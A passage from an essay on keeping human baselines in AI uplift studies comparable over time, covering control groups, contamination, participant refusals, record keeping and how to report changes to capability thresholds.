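- **Add a third group.** A non-inferiority trial that is too poor to detect any difference will make a useless drug look as good as the old one. *Through the looking glass* reports that the European Medicines Agency therefore suggests including a placebo group where possible. An uplift study can add a group that reliably has no AI.
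- **Allow for wrong assumptions in advance.** *Study design approaches for future active-controlled HIV prevention trials* recommends stating the criteria for success beforehand, with explicit allowances for error in outside estimates. For a weapons threshold, that means using the low end of the range for an old control score, because a lower baseline gives a higher uplift.
- **Keep an established treatment in every trial.** The same article recommends this for HIV prevention. AI researchers could keep an open-weights model from 2024 and give it to one group in each new study. If its advantage over the internet-only group shrank from 12 points to 4, today's search probably provides much of the same help. The 8-point change would still understate the drift, because the people with the old model use today's internet too.

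Contamination also occurs in drug trials. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* reports that if 10% of participants switch to the other treatment, the chance of wrongly accepting an inferior drug can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. That drug may then become the comparator for the next trial. Hidden AI use in a control group similarly shrinks the measured difference between groups in an uplift study.

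The parallel with drug trials fails in two ways. A drug stays chemically the same from one trial to the next, so constancy is at least plausible, but Google deliberately changes its search engine all the time. Placebos also still exist even where doctors can't ethically use them, whereas nobody can give participants the internet of 2023 and the habits people had then. A new AI-free group can show whether a study can detect uplift, but it can't replace a missing measurement of C0.

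### When people won't work without AI

New control groups also need willing participants, and METR's experiments with software developers show how quickly finding them can become a problem. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports on 16 experienced developers who completed 246 real tasks between February and June 2025, for $150 an hour. The researchers randomly decided whether each task allowed AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. When it was not, developers could not use chatbots or language-model code completion, but they could still use search engines, including any AI built into them.

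METR (2026) started a second experiment in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. This time the returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took an estimated 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR considers these estimates unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved.

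More developers had declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. One compared working without it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably contributed to the refusals. Among those who did join, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and one developer completed none of the tasks assigned to the no-AI condition. Some developers also worked on other things while AI agents were running, which made their hours hard to count.

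An invented example shows how much withheld tasks can matter. A developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours without AI. AI makes no difference to six of them and cuts the other four to two hours each, which reduces the total from 100 hours to 68, or by 32%. If the developer withholds three of those four from the study, it covers seven tasks, and AI reduces their total from 70 hours to 62, or by 11%.

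METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, and fixed tasks that developers can't choose. It could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. That would reduce the problem of withheld tasks, but more people would probably refuse to join, and the experiment would be less able to detect an effect.

Biology studies usually have fixed tasks already, but their participants can still refuse or leave. If people refuse before random assignment, the two groups remain comparable, though both consist of people willing to work without AI, who may be better at ordinary searching. If people leave after learning they are in the control group, the comparison becomes biased. In a linking study, even refusals before assignment can distort the measured drift. If 90% of the people invited in 2024 accepted but only 50% do in 2027, part of the apparent drift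 may be a change in who takes part. Researchers should therefore record how many people decline and ask whether the ban on AI was the reason.

Asking people how they would have done without AI is a poor substitute for a control group. In one of Anthropic's June exercises, graders estimated that plans which two-person teams produced in 16 hours with Mythos 5 would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI tools. In September, seven of nine participants in a similar exercise thought the task would have been impossible without the model. But such judgements can be wrong even about whether AI helped. The developers in the study by Becker and colleagues believed afterwards that AI had cut their working time by 20%, when it had increased it by 19%. Outside experts made the same mistake, with economists predicting a 39% reduction and machine-learning specialists a 38% reduction.

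### A schedule for upkeep

Whoever runs a study now can make today's baseline much easier to reconstruct by saving the following, with restricted access where the task is sensitive:

1. Every participant's original answers or laboratory records, as well as the scores. Without them, nobody can regrade the work. Small differences in published averages are otherwise hard to explain. For example, Anthropic reported 5.8 critical failures per protocol for Opus 4.5 in November 2025 but 5.6 for what appears to be the same group in April 2026.
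2. The rubric, the graders' instructions and a set of graded examples.
3. The recruitment notice, screening questions, pay, number of refusals and each participant's background, with consent to use the data in later comparisons.
4. The participants' search queries, with full copies of the results pages, the AI answers and the pages they opened.
5. Answers from the leading free chatbots to the study's questions, and copies of open-weights models.
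6. The prices and versions of any kits, equipment and software.

Between studies, someone should rerun the saved search queries about once a month and have a specialist compare the AI answers with the earlier ones. This takes little effort and can reveal a change long before a new trial could. METR proposes running in-depth trials about every six months, or recruiting participants continuously if constant evidence is necessary. It adds that this works only if the developer can tighten safeguards after release, which rules out models with published weights.

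A new internet-only group every year is a reasonable minimum for a developer that relies on one. Some changes should prompt a new group sooner:

| Change | When to recruit a new control group |
|---|---|
| A search engine changes its AI model or layout | If its AI answers now solve a hard step that they didn't solve before |
| A free AI tool improves | If the tool alone scores higher on a written task than the old control group did |
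| The task, time limit or kind of participant changes | Always |
| The rubric changes | If researchers can't regrade the old answers |
| A new model comes close to a threshold | If a plausible amount of drift would change the decision |

A better free chatbot affects a current baseline most, but it can also affect an internet-only group if a search engine adopts the same model.

### Changing the baseline without hiding a crossed threshold

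A developer that updates its baseline has to update the required uplift as well. Suppose a threshold requires an uplift of k points over the old baseline C0. People with the model then cross it at a score of C0 + k. If the developer moves to a new baseline C1, the required uplift becomes

k − (C1 − C0).

In the invented scores used earlier, people average 30 with the tools available on the fixed date and 45 with today's web search. A threshold of 20 points over the old baseline is a score of 50, which is 5 points over the new baseline. A model that brings people to 52 crosses the threshold whichever baseline is used. If the developer changed the baseline but kept the 20 points, the threshold would rise to 65 and the same model would appear to fall 13 points short.

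If the formula gives zero or less, people can already reach the threshold score with the new baseline tools, and the developer should say so publicly. The developer may still decide that the old threshold was too strict, but it should then present the new threshold as a change to its rule about acceptable risk.

Anthropic's virology trials show why a report that changes a criterion should also state the old one. In November 2025, the company said that an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of 18 in the group with the model would be an important sign of growing capability, as would an uplift of more than 2 times. In April 2026, people with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3. By then, Anthropic had changed its benchmark to fewer than 1.8 critical failures and no longer included a ratio to the control group. The company had warned that it might update the criteria, which it called highly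 conservative, and it now used the trial as evidence about known weapons instead of state programmes. It published the 4.3 and applied its protections against known weapons to the model. But its account of the April trial didn't mention the old threshold of 4.5, so readers would have to compare the two documents to notice that the result had met it.

Anthropic was more open about a change to an automated virology test. In September 2026, it reported two models' scores on both the old and new versions. Mythos 5 scored 0.56 on the old version and 0.59 on the new one, while Opus 5 scored 0.59 and 0.55. The differences are small, but the two models switched order, which readers could not have seen from the new scores alone.

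When a developer redefines its human baseline, it should announce the new definition before it sees the next model's results, then report at least one model's results against both the old and new baselines, using the same tasks and graders. If a model crossed the old threshold, the developer should keep that model's safeguards unless it separately justifies removing them. With each later change, the developer should also report the total drift since the original baseline, so that readers can see how small changes add up.
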